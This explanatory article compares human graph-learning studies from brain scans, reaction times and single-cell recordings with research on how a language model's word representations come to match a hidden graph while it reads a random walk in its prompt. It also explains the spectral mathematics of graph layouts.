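# Human graph learning and the in-context reorganization of representations in language models

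## The shared task, the mathematics of graph layouts and the question

Psychologists and neuroscientists use the term "graph learning" for how people who watch a long sequence of events pick up the network of relations behind it, often without noticing. In a typical experiment, pictures appear on a screen one at a time in an order that looks random, but a hidden rule allows only certain pictures to follow each one. Brain scans afterwards suggest that pictures close together in the hidden network have come to evoke similar activity, even in people who cannot say that there was a rule. In 2025, researchers reported a similar experiment on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with words in place of pictures. These models represent each word as a long list of numbers, and as a model processes the sequence, the lists change until a plot of them looks like the hidden network.

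The researchers who ran the second experiment said the first had found much the same thing. To judge whether it did, we need to know what the learners see and what it means for a set of numbers to "look like" a network.

### The task

A graph is a set of nodes and edges, where each edge joins two nodes. Nodes that share an edge are neighbours. The experimenter chooses a graph, such as a ring, a square grid or a community graph (dense clusters of nodes with only a few edges between clusters), and assigns an arbitrary item to each node. A random walk then produces the sequence of items by starting at some node and repeatedly moving to a neighbour picked at random. The learner sees the item at each visited node, one at a time, and never sees a drawing of the graph.

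Six words can be arranged on a ring in the order apple, sand, math, bird, car, water, with water next to apple again. A walk on this ring might go apple, sand, math, sand, apple, water, car. Each step reveals at most one edge, so a learner can work out that the words form a ring only by combining several edges.

In *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017) showed 23 people such a walk over objects and scanned their brains on a later day. The participants' stated task was to learn which button went with each object's orientation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the text version, graph tracing, in *ICLR*, a paper on how language models form representations of what they read. The model reads the walk as a string of words and must predict a valid next word. Its score at each step is the total probability it gives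 to the current word's neighbours. On the six-word ring, a model that spread its probability evenly over the six words would score 1/3, and one that gave it all to the two neighbours would score 1. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same task and score with 3×3 and 4×4 grids of common nouns. It assigns words to nodes afresh in each of 200 trials, so that a model cannot have memorised the layout in training.

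### From a walk to a map

The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j share an edge, and a 0 otherwise. The diagonal matrix D holds each node's degree, which is its number of neighbours. Dividing each row of A by the node's degree gives the transition matrix T = D⁻¹A. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a walk now at node i goes to node j next. On the ring, every row of T has two entries of 1/2.

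T contains everything a learner needs to do graph tracing perfectly. The entries of T² are the probabilities two steps ahead, and those of T³ are the probabilities three steps ahead. The successor representation, I + γT + γ²T² + …, adds up all the powers of T with a discount γ below 1. It describes each node by how often a walk starting there will visit every node, with later visits counting for less. Garvert and colleagues found that a measure of this kind fitted their data best.

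None of this is a map yet. To get one, give every node a number x, as if pinning it to a point on a line, and see how far apart neighbours lie. The Dirichlet energy is the sum over all edges of (xᵢ − xⱼ)². The lecture notes *Spectral Graph Drawing* offer a physical picture, with identical springs stretched along the edges: the energy is low when the springs are short. In terms of the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, the same sum is xᵀLx. If each node has a whole vector instead of one number, as in a brain or a language model, the energies of the separate coordinates simply add up. (Park and colleagues sum over ordered pairs of nodes, which counts every edge twice but has no effect on which layouts come out lowest.)

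The lowest possible energy is zero, and any layout that puts all the nodes on one point reaches it. Halving every coordinate also cuts the energy to a quarter without changing the layout's shape. Lall explains in *Graph Embeddings and Spectral Methods* that the problem is therefore meaningful only if we fix the centre and scale, by requiring the coordinates to average zero and their squares to add up to a fixed amount. Under those conditions, the best layout on a line is an eigenvector of L, a vector that L only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. The energy of an eigenvector of length 1 equals its eigenvalue, so smaller eigenvalues correspond to smoother layouts. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 and belongs to the constant vector, which the centring rules out, so the eigenvector with the next smallest eigenvalue gives the best layout.

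Spielman (2016), in *Graphs, Vectors, and Matrices*, describes Hall's 1970 proposal for drawing a graph in the plane. Hall also required the two coordinates to be uncorrelated, since otherwise the second would copy the first. The solution is then the second and third eigenvectors, or any rotation of the pair. These are the spectral coordinates of the nodes.

The six-node ring is small enough to do by hand. Every node has two neighbours, so L replaces the value at each node with twice that value minus the values on either side. Rajaraman (2012) proves that a ring of n nodes has the eigenvalues 2 − 2cos(2πk/n), and that the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves that go k times around the ring. For n = 6, k = 0 gives 0. Setting k = 1 gives 1 twice, once for the sine and once for the cosine, and k = 2 gives 3 twice. With k = 3 the sine is zero at every node, which leaves a single 4. The six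 eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, and the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 are:

| Node | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 0 |
| sand | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| math | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| bird | −1 | 0 |
| car | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| water | 0.5 | −0.87 |

As a check on one entry, L turns the cosine column's value at sand, 0.5, into 2 × 0.5 − 1 − (−0.5) = 0.5, which is 1 times the original. Each row, read as a pair of coordinates, is a point on a circle of radius 1, with 60 degrees between one word and the next. The circle comes entirely from which words are neighbours. Because both eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, rotating the circle doesn't change its energy, so its orientation is arbitrary. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 3 give a triangle instead, with apple and bird at one corner, sand and car at another, and math and water at the third. That layout also comes from the graph, but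 at the same scale its energy is three times as high.

On the ring, as on any graph where every node has the same number of neighbours d, L and T have the same eigenvectors because T = I − L/d. The successor representation also has these eigenvectors, since it is a sum of powers of T. Mark, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models*, relied on this equivalence for hexagonal graphs and proposed such eigenvectors as a model of how people transfer knowledge from one graph to another. The equivalence fails on a square grid with borders, because a corner has two neighbours and an inner node has four. A long random walk therefore visits each inner node twice as often as each corner. On such a grid, evidence that a representation "follows the graph" does not establish which of these matrices it follows.

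Some graphs also lack a good spectral drawing. Spielman points out that random graphs and large social networks cannot have a nice picture in the plane. Spectral drawings can also put distinct nodes at the same point. This happens in many community graphs, where two neighbours can have all their other neighbours in common. Such nodes satisfy the same equation, so every smooth eigenvector gives them the same value. A learner with only perfect two-dimensional spectral coordinates could not tell these members of a cluster apart.

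### Reading a layout out of a model and out of a brain

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the standard design, each token position carries a vector called the residual stream, which successive layers read and add to. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of what they hold, so the vector at "sand" can depend on the words before it. Training sets the model's parameters (also called weights), which stay fixed while the model reads a prompt. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour that comes from the prompt alone.

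Park and colleagues averaged each word's residual-stream vectors over a recent stretch of the walk to get one vector per word. To plot these vectors, which have thousands of coordinates, they used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average vector from each one, then finds the direction along which the resulting vectors spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The first two directions are the axes of the plot.

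PCA doesn't use the graph, so a ring in the plot tells us something about the representations, but it doesn't show that distances between words match distances along the ring. Suppose the six words start with vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, so that all pairs are equally distant, and reading the walk only gives neighbours a slight overlap, an inner product of 0.1. The squared distance is then 1.8 between neighbours and 2 between all other pairs, so words two steps apart are exactly as distant as words on opposite sides of the ring. PCA still puts the six words on a perfect circle, because the overlaps follow A, and on a ring A has the same eigenvectors as L. However, the two axes capture only 46 percent of the total spread, compared with 40 percent for the original vectors and 100 percent for a true circle. The energy divided by the total spread also distinguishes the cases,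 at 2.4 for the original vectors, 2.25 for the slightly overlapping ones and 1 for the circle.

Brains are harder to read because functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen and averages over thousands of cells in each small block of tissue, which hides much of the fine pattern. Garvert and colleagues worked around this with fMRI adaptation, in which a brain region responds less to an item when the item just before it had a similar representation there. If the response to bird is weaker after math than after apple, the region presumably represents bird as closer to math than to apple. The method gives distances between pairs of items, and the researcher has to reconstruct a map from them. Recordings from single neurons also support the human result. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* reports such recordings from patients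 with implanted electrodes, in whom the structure of the population's activity closely resembled the graph behind a picture sequence.

### What Park and colleagues claim about the human studies

Park and colleagues mention the human work three times. In the introduction, they call their results similar to earlier ones from people in a similar setup. When they define the task, they make the stronger claim that a visual version of it "has been used to elicit very similar results with human subjects". In the discussion, they add that brain scans of people who saw random walks show a structured representation of the graph in the hippocampal-entorhinal cortex, a region deep in the temporal lobe that also maps physical space.

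They cite five works for the strongest of these statements, but only the study by Garvert and colleagues really fits the description, so "very similar results" is too generous a summary. Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, which Park and colleagues cite in its 2024 version, scanned people to test whether activity patterns carry over from one graph to another of the same form. The patterns carried over for hexagonal grids, but there was no clear evidence that they did for community graphs. The 2020 study by Mark and colleagues contains behavioural experiments and computational models but no brain scans. Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, present an artificial neural network and compare its units with recorded brain cells, so their paper is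 not a human experiment. Brady, Konkle and Alvarez (2009), in *Compression in Visual Working Memory*, showed that people can hold more items in working memory when there are regularities among them, which has little to do with maps of graphs.

### Precedent or analogy

Park and colleagues don't describe the human studies as a historical precedent, meaning an earlier finding that inspired their work. In their abstract, they credit conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. In their statement of author contributions, they trace the task to a related project on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They may have had the human studies in mind too, but they present the resemblance as an intriguing parallel.

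A precedent, in the evidential sense, is an earlier finding that makes a later one more credible, whether or not anyone had it in mind. How much more credible depends on what the two cases share. If brains and language models arrive at their layouts by the same kind of process, the human data are an earlier test of that process. But perhaps almost any system that tracks which items occur together ends up representing neighbours alike. In that case, the human result makes the model result less surprising but doesn't show how the model arrives at its layout. The same question arises for layouts that networks acquire in training. Park and colleagues build on a finding by Engels and colleagues that the days of the week lie on a circle inside a language model, which acquired this layout in training rather than from a random walk in the prompt.

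Two results that look alike are enough for an analogy, but a precedent that counts as evidence must meet a higher standard, set by five tests. A case can partly pass each test.

1. Is the input of the same kind? The baseline is a random walk, one item at a time, with no further hints. Some experiments used isolated pairs of neighbours, including the 2020 study by Mark and colleagues and, for its rings, the one by Park and colleagues. Pairs are harder to learn from, because the learner rarely sees a path close into a loop and so more graphs remain possible. The network of Whittington and colleagues had extra help, since at each step it also received the action that had led there, such as a move north.

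2. Is the geometry the same? The weak version of this test asks only that neighbours lie closer together than other pairs. The strong version asks for spectral coordinates, which on the six-node ring means squared distances in the proportion 1 to 3 to 4 for nodes one, two and three links apart. Garvert and colleagues saw a map-like order in their scans but no evidence that the brain places the objects in a Euclidean space, so a pass on the weak version does not settle the strong one.

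3. Does the same process generate it? Park and colleagues hypothesise that the model implicitly minimises the Dirichlet energy. A code for future states, like the successor representation, could produce a similar layout, and so could simply blending each item with the items next to it. On a ring all three lead to the same circle in a PCA plot.

4. Does the learner use it for the same thing? Whittington and colleagues note that anyone who has experienced every transition can predict perfectly from memory, without any abstract grasp of the structure. Good predictions in graph tracing are therefore weak evidence that the layout does any work. Judging which of two items is closer to a third asks for more, and so does the test in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), where a model has to apply what it picked up from the walk after an interval of several tokens.

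5. Is the learning of the same kind? Whittington and colleagues gave their network two sets of connections: slow ones that learn what many environments have in common, and fast ones that change at every step to store what is where in the current environment. A language model reading a walk changes none of its weights. What it has picked up exists only in the vectors it computes from that text, and without the text it is gone. In people something lasts. Garvert and colleagues found their map on a later day, and *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* describes a map, independent of the particular pictures, that appeared in the days between two scans. The human findings could therefore turn out to be a closer match for the layouts that networks acquire in training than for the ones that form in a prompt.

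## What people learn from a random walk over a graph

Researchers have looked for signs of the hidden graph in how quickly people press keys, where they feel one event ends and another begins, blood flow in the brain, and the firing of single cells. Most of the evidence comes from five experiments. Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure*, showed people pictures from a community graph. Kahn, Karuza and colleagues (2017), in *Network constraints on learnability of probabilistic motor sequences*, used key presses instead of pictures. The other three are two brain-scanning studies, one by Garvert and colleagues and one by Mark and colleagues (2026), and a study of single-cell recordings by Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues, *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*.

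| Experiment | Graph | People | Exposure | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schapiro and colleagues | 15 pictures in three communities | 20 in the scanner | 35 minutes before the scan | Event boundaries; similarity of activity patterns |
| Kahn and colleagues | 15 key combinations; communities, a lattice or random links | 30 for the main result | 1,500 responses | Reaction time |
| Garvert and colleagues | 12 objects | 23 scanned, 26 others timed | 1,596 presentations, about 53 minutes | fMRI adaptation or reaction time, a day later |
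| Tacikowski and colleagues | 6 pictures of people | 17 patients | 726 presentations | Firing of single cells |
| Mark and colleagues (2026) | Two hexagonal grids, two community graphs, 35 to 42 pictures each | 28 | Four days of training | Activity patterns shared between graphs |

### Slower responses between communities

People are good at learning which things tend to follow which, and rare transitions surprise them. This makes it hard to test whether they also learn about clusters. If transitions between clusters are rarer than other transitions, their rarity alone could explain why people find them surprising.

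Schapiro and colleagues avoided this problem with a graph in which every transition is equally likely. Its 15 nodes fall into three communities of five. Within a community, the three inner nodes connect to all four other members. The two border nodes connect to the inner nodes but not to each other, and each also connects to a border node in another community. Every node therefore has four neighbours, and the walk moves to each of them with probability 1/4.

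Only 3 of the 30 edges run between communities, so one move in ten crosses to another community, and the walk stays in a community for ten pictures on average. Yet from a border node, the walk moves to each of the three inner nodes or the node across the border with equal probability, 1/4. The communities show up only over two or more steps. Two inner nodes of the same community have three common neighbours, so a walk that starts at one has a probability of 3 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 3/16, of being at the other two steps later. For two nodes joined by an edge between communities, the probability is 0, because they have no common neighbours. For the two border nodes of one community, it is also 3/16, although neither ever directly follows the other.

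When Schapiro and colleagues asked people to divide the sequence into events, they tended to place the boundaries where the walk crossed from one cluster of the graph to another. People who tracked only single-step probabilities would have had no reason to place them there.

Reaction times show the same effect without requiring explicit judgements. Kahn and colleagues lit up one or two of five squares on a screen, and participants pressed the matching keys with one hand. Five single keys and ten pairs make 15 combinations, one for each node. Among the 30 people who each made 1,500 responses on the community graph, moves between communities took 63.6 milliseconds longer than moves within a community, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 29 to 98. This effect is small compared with that of practice, which cut the average response time by nearly 500 milliseconds.

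Later estimates are smaller. *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory* (2018) gives a difference of 35 milliseconds. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), with 173 participants, crossings took 39 milliseconds longer than moves between inner nodes, and 31 milliseconds longer than moves within a community that involved a border node. The two kinds of move within a community differed by only 7 milliseconds, so nearly all of the delay comes at the crossing itself rather than building up as the walk nears the edge of a community. *Functional brain network architecture supporting the learning of social networks in humans* (2019) reports the slowing both when the graph stood for a social network and in a non-social version of the same task.

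The shape of the whole graph also affects how quickly people respond. Kahn and colleagues found faster responses on the community graph than on a lattice, a grid that wraps around at its edges, even though every node in both has four neighbours. *How humans learn and represent networks* (2019), a review, lists this among the field's main findings. It also reports that people respond more slowly after nodes with many neighbours, where each next item is less likely, so they evidently learn transition probabilities as well as the larger structure. Kahn and colleagues also switched participants to a sequence in which any combination could follow any other. Participants responded 25.5 milliseconds more slowly to transitions that the earlier graph had ruled out than to familiar ones, which confirmed that they had learned particular edges.

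The slowing at crossings may have a simpler explanation, though. While the walk is inside a community, the same five items keep coming back, so the first item after a crossing has usually not appeared for a while. People may just be slower to respond to an item they haven't responded to recently.

To remove these repetitions, Kahn and colleagues gave 59 people 1,500 trials of a random walk followed by 500 trials of a Hamiltonian walk, which visits every node once before revisiting any. On the Hamiltonian walk, crossings took only 7.2 milliseconds longer, with a confidence interval from −13 to 27. The people who slowed most at crossings on the random walk also tended to slow most on the Hamiltonian walk, with a correlation of 0.8, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that the effect had shrunk but persisted. But a strong correlation around an average near zero implies that some participants were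 faster at crossings. The average tests more directly whether people in general had learned the communities, and it did not differ reliably from zero, though the interval is wide enough to allow a real effect of about 20 milliseconds. Recent repetition seems likely to account for a good part of the original 63.6 milliseconds, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the slowdown remains without it.

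Even if repetition played no part in the slowing, we could infer little from it about the geometry of the brain's representations. A reaction time measures how ready someone was for an item when it followed another, and many different arrangements of the items in the brain could produce the same reaction time.

### Similar brain patterns within a community

Brain scans allow a more direct comparison because they give a pattern of activity for each picture. *Facilitating open-science with realistic fMRI simulation* (Ellis, Baldassano, Schapiro and colleagues, 2020) describes the scanning experiment in detail. Twenty participants saw random walks for 35 minutes outside the scanner, then random walks alternating with Hamiltonian paths inside it. The analysis used only the Hamiltonian paths and excluded the first three pictures of each, so that no analyzed picture had just appeared in the preceding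 random walk.

For each cube of brain tissue 3 voxels wide (a voxel is the smallest block that the scanner measures), the researchers correlated the activity patterns for every pair of pictures. Pictures from the same community evoked more similar patterns than pictures from different communities in some regions, including the inferior frontal gyrus and the superior temporal gyrus. Both gyri are on the outer surface of the brain, some distance from the hippocampal-entorhinal region that Park and colleagues had in mind when they compared their language models with people.

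The similarity of the patterns within a community is harder to determine. Ellis and colleagues simulated brain data with the same noise as the real scans and inserted different layouts of the 15 pictures. The layouts ranged from tight, with the five members of each community at a single point, to loose, with all edges of the graph the same length. A tight layout with a weak signal and a loose layout with a stronger signal both reproduced the real result, at plausible signal strengths. Higher average similarity within communities is therefore consistent with a brain that has merged the members of each community and with one that keeps them well apart.

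The order of the pictures in the scanner also matters. Only one edge joins each pair of communities, so a Hamiltonian path has to visit the members of a community more or less in a row. Pictures from the same community therefore appear close together in time, and the fMRI signal is so slow that the responses to successive pictures overlap. An analysis has to separate the effect of this timing from what people learned beforehand. In the simulations, shuffling the pictures weakened the measured effect at the short gaps used in the experiment, especially for loose layouts, but made little difference at longer gaps. One likely reason is that the overlap between responses made the communities easier to detect. The simulations also suggest that 20 people were enough to find an effect of plausible size, so the small sample is less of a concern here than the interpretation.

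*Incidental learning of predictive temporal context within cortical representations of visual shape* divides the brain into many parcels and corrects for the similarity between scans taken close together in time. In 14 parcels, objects from different communities were easier to tell apart than objects from the same community, as in the scans by Schapiro and colleagues. In 13 other parcels, objects from the same community were easier to tell apart. Both results were statistically consistent, so the claim that the brain represents members of a community as more alike holds only for some regions.

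### A map of objects on the following day

Garvert and colleagues avoided the timing problem by separating learning from testing. On the first day, participants did the orientation task with 12 objects, shown in an order that followed the graph. On the second day, they saw only seven of the objects, in a random order in which each object followed every other object 30 times in all. In the scanner, they watched for small grey patches, a task that, like the orientation task, had nothing to do with the graph.

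In the first day's sequence, at least three other objects had to come between two appearances of the same object, so the random walk could never step straight back to the object it had just left. The plain random walk of graph tracing, which is given to language models, has no such restriction and often makes these returns. The restriction removes the rapid repetitions that make the reaction-time results hard to interpret, but it also means that the people and the models received different kinds of input.

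Garvert and colleagues searched the whole brain for fMRI adaptation that weakened with distance in the graph, and found it in the entorhinal cortex on both sides. On the left, whether the effect is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the size of the area they correct for. With a mask covering the entorhinal cortex and the adjoining subiculum, the p-value is 0.014 on the left and 0.006 on the right. With a larger mask that also includes the hippocampus and the parahippocampal cortex, the values are 0.058 and 0.026.

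Effect sizes measured at the strongest point in a whole-brain search are inflated, because researchers choose that point for its strength. Garvert and colleagues therefore split the effect into two independent comparisons, one between neighbours and all other pairs, and one between pairs two links apart and pairs three links apart. They used each comparison to choose a region and tested the other one there. Both were significant (p = 0.03), with effects of about half a standard deviation across the 23 participants. They also tested a location taken from an earlier study of physical space. There, pairs one and three links apart differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, but pairs one and two links apart did not differ reliably (p = 0.11), although they did across the anatomical region as a whole (p = 0.03). The evidence for a gradient with distance is good, but the evidence for each separate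 step depends on which voxels the analysis includes.

Garvert and colleagues used one regression to test whether the signal depended on the number of links between two objects or on the time that usually passed between them on the first day. The number of links predicted the signal (p = 0.003) and the time did not (p = 0.22). Participants had by chance seen some transitions more often in one direction than the other, yet a distance that ignored direction predicted the signal better than one that took it into account. This is what we would expect of a map, and it counts against a simple record of which object followed which.

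To draw the map, the researchers averaged the responses over all participants to get one value for each pair of objects. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places the objects as points on a plane so that the distances between them match these values as closely as possible. The distances on the map had a correlation of 0.65 with the link distances in the graph, and none of the links crossed.

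Multidimensional scaling produces a picture from any table, even a meaningless one, so the picture's fit to the graph has to be tested against chance. Garvert and colleagues rearranged the seven links among the seven objects in other ways, and only 0.28 percent of these alternative graphs fitted the picture as well as the true one. The absence of crossed links is weaker evidence, since 13 percent of the alternatives had none either. The map is based on only 21 distances, averaged over 23 people, so it doesn't establish that any single participant's entorhinal cortex contained such a layout.

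None of the scanned participants reported noticing any structure, even when the researchers asked directly. A separate group of 26 completed the same first day and then repeated the orientation task with the objects in random order. They responded more slowly when the previous object was further away in the graph, as measured by a distance based on all the paths between the two objects. The number of links between the objects did not predict response times (p = 0.69).

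Later work suggests that the hippocampus can hold more than one kind of map. In *Hippocampal spatio-predictive cognitive maps adaptively guide reward generalization*, Garvert, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had 48 people explore a virtual arena containing objects. Signals in the hippocampus reflected both the spatial distances between the objects and the order in which each person had come across them.

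### Single cells that begin to respond to neighbours

Tacikowski and colleagues could check directly whether a cell that responds to one picture starts to respond to that picture's neighbours too, which brain scans can't show. They recorded from electrodes that surgeons had implanted in 17 patients with epilepsy to find where their seizures began. In a screening session, usually a day or two before the main experiment, the patients looked at about 120 images, and the researchers chose for each patient six pictures of people that particular cells responded to strongly.

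They assigned the six pictures at random to a graph shaped like a triangle, with three outer nodes at the corners and three inner nodes halfway along the sides. An outer node has two neighbours and an inner node has four, and any two nodes that are not neighbours are two links apart. The patients first saw the pictures in an order unrelated to the graph and judged whether each one showed a man or a woman. Then, in six phases of random walks over the graph, they judged whether each picture was mirrored. The last phase repeated the first.

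The researchers recorded 1,456 units across the brain, each a single cell or a few cells that the electrode could not separate. Of the 546 units in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, 97 came to respond more strongly to the neighbours of their preferred picture than to the other pictures. These made up 16 percent of the units in the hippocampus and 20 percent in the entorhinal cortex, which is more than chance would produce, though not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.012 and 0.024). The researchers selected these units because their response to neighbours had grown during the walks, so that growth is not further evidence. The last phase is a fairer test because it played no part in the selection, and the response to neighbours was still stronger there than at the start (p = 0.018).

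A second analysis used all 546 units rather than selected cells. The researchers trained a decoder, a program that estimates which picture a patient is looking at from the units' firing, on data from the first phase. In later phases the decoder gave less and less probability to the correct picture and more and more to its neighbours, while the probabilities of the other pictures did not change significantly. Electrode recordings can drift over time, which would make the decoder less accurate but would not favour neighbours over other pictures. The 910 units elsewhere in the brain showed no consistent effect of this sort.

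Two features of the graph complicate the result. First, a random walk visits the inner nodes about twice as often as the outer ones, so the cells might have been responding to familiarity. However, Tacikowski and colleagues found no overall difference between the responses to inner and outer nodes, and their main findings held when they analysed either kind of node alone. Second, all pictures that are not neighbours are the same number of links apart, so the brain could have produced much of the pattern just by associating pairs of pictures seen together. The researchers therefore tested five more patients on a diamond-shaped graph with longer distances. Cells in the hippocampus responded more strongly to pictures two links from their preferred picture than to pictures three links away, which associations between neighbours alone would not predict.

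The researchers also recovered a layout of all six pictures, and a measure based on likely future pictures fitted it best. They had to pool cells from 21 recording sessions to do this, with an average of 26 hippocampal and entorhinal units per session. The recovered graph, like the map by Garvert and colleagues, is a group-level result. It also faded somewhat after the walks ended. In the last phase, the fit to link distances was no longer reliably better than before the walks (p = 0.23), and the fit to the predictive measure was only just reliably better (p = 0.043).

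The patients' behaviour also changed. In the last phase, they responded more slowly to transitions that the graph did not allow, although none reported noticing any graph-like order.

### Activity patterns shared by graphs of the same form

Mark and colleagues (2026) looked for activity patterns shared between graphs that differed in both size and pictures. The nodes of a 36-picture grid and a 42-picture grid have no natural pairing, so the activity that a picture evokes in one grid can't be compared with the activity evoked by a counterpart in the other.

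The researchers examine how voxels vary together. They record the activity of 100 neighbouring voxels while someone looks at short sequences from the first graph, then use principal component analysis to find the main combinations of voxels. They then measure how much of the variation during the second graph these combinations explain, starting with the most important ones. If the first few explain a large share, the same groups of voxels rise and fall together in both graphs.

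The participants in this experiment were learning deliberately. They saw pairs of neighbouring pictures along a random walk, and the researchers encouraged them to make up stories that connected the pictures. They spent two days on the hexagonal grids and then two days on the community graphs, with regular tests. The sample leans towards good learners, because the researchers trained two people for each place in the scanner and chose the better one. The researchers scanned 34 people and excluded six who had moved too much or become sleepy.

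In the right entorhinal cortex, patterns from one hexagonal grid explained activity during the other better than patterns from the community graphs did. The effect also appeared in a region taken from the researchers' own earlier experiment, where it was about 0.7 standard deviations across the 28 participants. This is evidence that the entorhinal cortex reuses something from one grid to the next. The analysis does not give the position of any picture, so it can't show whether activity within either grid is laid out like the grid.

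The community graphs showed no clear effect, largely because the method found little similarity even between separate scanning runs with the same community graph. There was hardly any stable pattern that could have carried over to another graph, so the data don't support the conclusion that the brain represents each community graph in its own way. Mark and colleagues suggest that the similarity may have been low because the entorhinal cortex distinguishes only between pictures that connect two communities and pictures that don't. Most of the short sequences in the scanner would then have evoked nearly the same activity. They also report, with caution, a weak effect for community graphs in part of the prefrontal cortex.

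The participants had learned the communities. Before the scan, 26 of the 28 could say that the pictures came in groups. They could not describe the structure of the hexagonal grids, although these were the only graphs that produced a clear result in the entorhinal cortex.

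## How a language model's representations change as it reads a random walk

When a language model's parameters are public, researchers can read every number it computes, so they don't have to infer a map from blood flow or the activity of a few dozen cells. Park and colleagues did most of their work on Llama-3.1-8B, a public model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it sequences of words generated from a hidden graph and followed each word's vector through the layers as the sequence grew.

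### From prompt to picture

The researchers used three graphs: a 4×4 square grid, a ring of 10 nodes and a honeycomb-like hexagonal lattice of 30 nodes. The nodes were familiar words such as apple, opera and math, each a single token, so every visit to a node produces one vector per layer. They placed the words at random, so the words' ordinary meanings can't explain a layout that matches the graph. For the ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

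They averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 tokens of the prompt, separately for each layer, and plotted the averages with PCA. Some words can easily be absent from those 50 tokens, so they ran one prompt starting at each node.

These averages all come from one model, unlike the group-level maps from brain scans and single cells. The averaging window stays at 50 tokens however long the prompt gets, so more averaging can't explain why the picture is clearer late in a prompt.

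### The layout by layer and length

After 1,400 tokens of a walk on the square grid, the averaged vectors in layer 26 form a recognisable grid, with neighbouring words close together. The grid is less clear earlier in the prompt and in the early layers, where the words' usual meanings still strongly influence the vectors. In one arrangement of the ring, apple and orange were on opposite sides. In layer 6 their vectors were close together, as one would expect of two fruits, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, and more so in longer prompts.

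The model's layout of the square grid is uneven, with wider gaps in the middle than at the edges. The spectral coordinates of a 4×4 grid, which depend only on which words are neighbours, are uneven in the same way. Along each axis they follow a cosine, which puts the four rows at 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so the middle gap is 1.4 times as wide as the outer ones. Park and colleagues attribute the unevenness to frequency, since a random walk visits the four inner words more often than the others. But it is not good evidence that the layout also reflects frequency, because the spectral coordinates are uneven without it.

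The choice of layer matters for the ring. The researchers plotted the grid and the hexagonal lattice from the last layer of their other models, but they plotted the ring from earlier layers, between 10 and 20. When they compared Llama's ring with the spectral coordinates, they used layer 10 because the ring was visible there. This shows that some layer arranges the words in a ring, which is a weaker claim than that the model as a whole does.

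### Energy falls before accuracy rises

The Dirichlet energy uses every coordinate of the vectors, whereas a plot shows only two directions. For all three graphs, the energy fell as the prompt grew but never reached zero. Shrinking the whole layout would also lower the energy, so Park and colleagues repeated the measurement with the vectors rescaled to a fixed spread. The results were similar but noisier, especially for the ring.

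Accuracy here is the total probability that the model assigns to valid next words. On the 4×4 grid, spreading probability evenly over the 16 words would give an average score of about 0.20. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* repeats the grid experiment on the same Llama model and reports a score of about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. By then the walk has crossed each of the grid's 24 edges about 20 times in each direction. A model can score high without learning the whole graph. If it learned only one neighbour of each word and always put all its probability on that neighbour, it would score 1.

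The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply, and Park and colleagues found the same order in all the models they tested. They infer that the model learns the structure first and that this allows it to make valid predictions. But the same order could also occur if the layout played no part in the predictions. The vectors may pick up traces of neighbouring words early on, and the predictions may improve once the evidence in the prompt outweighs the patterns the model learned from ordinary text. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to alter the vectors or the attention heads and see whether the predictions change.

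It is also unclear why the grid layout takes so long to appear. The same replication attributes the layout to attention heads that copy information from the preceding word, but these heads are active from the start of the prompt. If they were the whole explanation, the layout should appear sooner.

### A bend in the accuracy curve

Accuracy rises slowly at first and then, after a fairly distinct bend, much faster. Park and colleagues located the bend by fitting two straight lines to the curve. They found it on grids, rings and hexagonal lattices of many sizes, and it came later on larger graphs. For grids of m × m words, the position of the bend follows a power law, growing in proportion to m raised to a fixed exponent. The paper describes m as both the side length of the grid and the number of nodes, which affects how to interpret the exponent because the number of nodes is the square of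 the side length.

The abstract describes the change as a "sudden re-organization", but the caption to the energy curves describes the model as developing its representation continuously. The accuracy curves are also continuous, and only their slope changes. Part of this bend may come from plotting prompt length on a logarithmic scale, which would make even a learner that gained the same amount of accuracy with every word appear to improve slowly and then quickly. The bend moves with the size of the graph, which helps show how much text the model needs but doesn't establish that the model switches from one way of processing the prompt to another.

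Park and colleagues hypothesize that the bend reflects a process like bond percolation in physics, in which edges are added at random between unconnected nodes. Small clusters form and grow, and at a critical density of edges one large cluster emerges. The model's layout might come together in a similar way once the prompt has revealed enough edges. The mathematics of the energy gives this some support. While the known edges leave the graph in separate pieces, a layout can reach zero energy by putting all the words of each piece on a single point. A plot of that layout would distinguish the pieces but would not show how the words within each piece connect.

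They add that "the analogy is still loose". Their graphs are small, which blurs any transition, and a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least 100.

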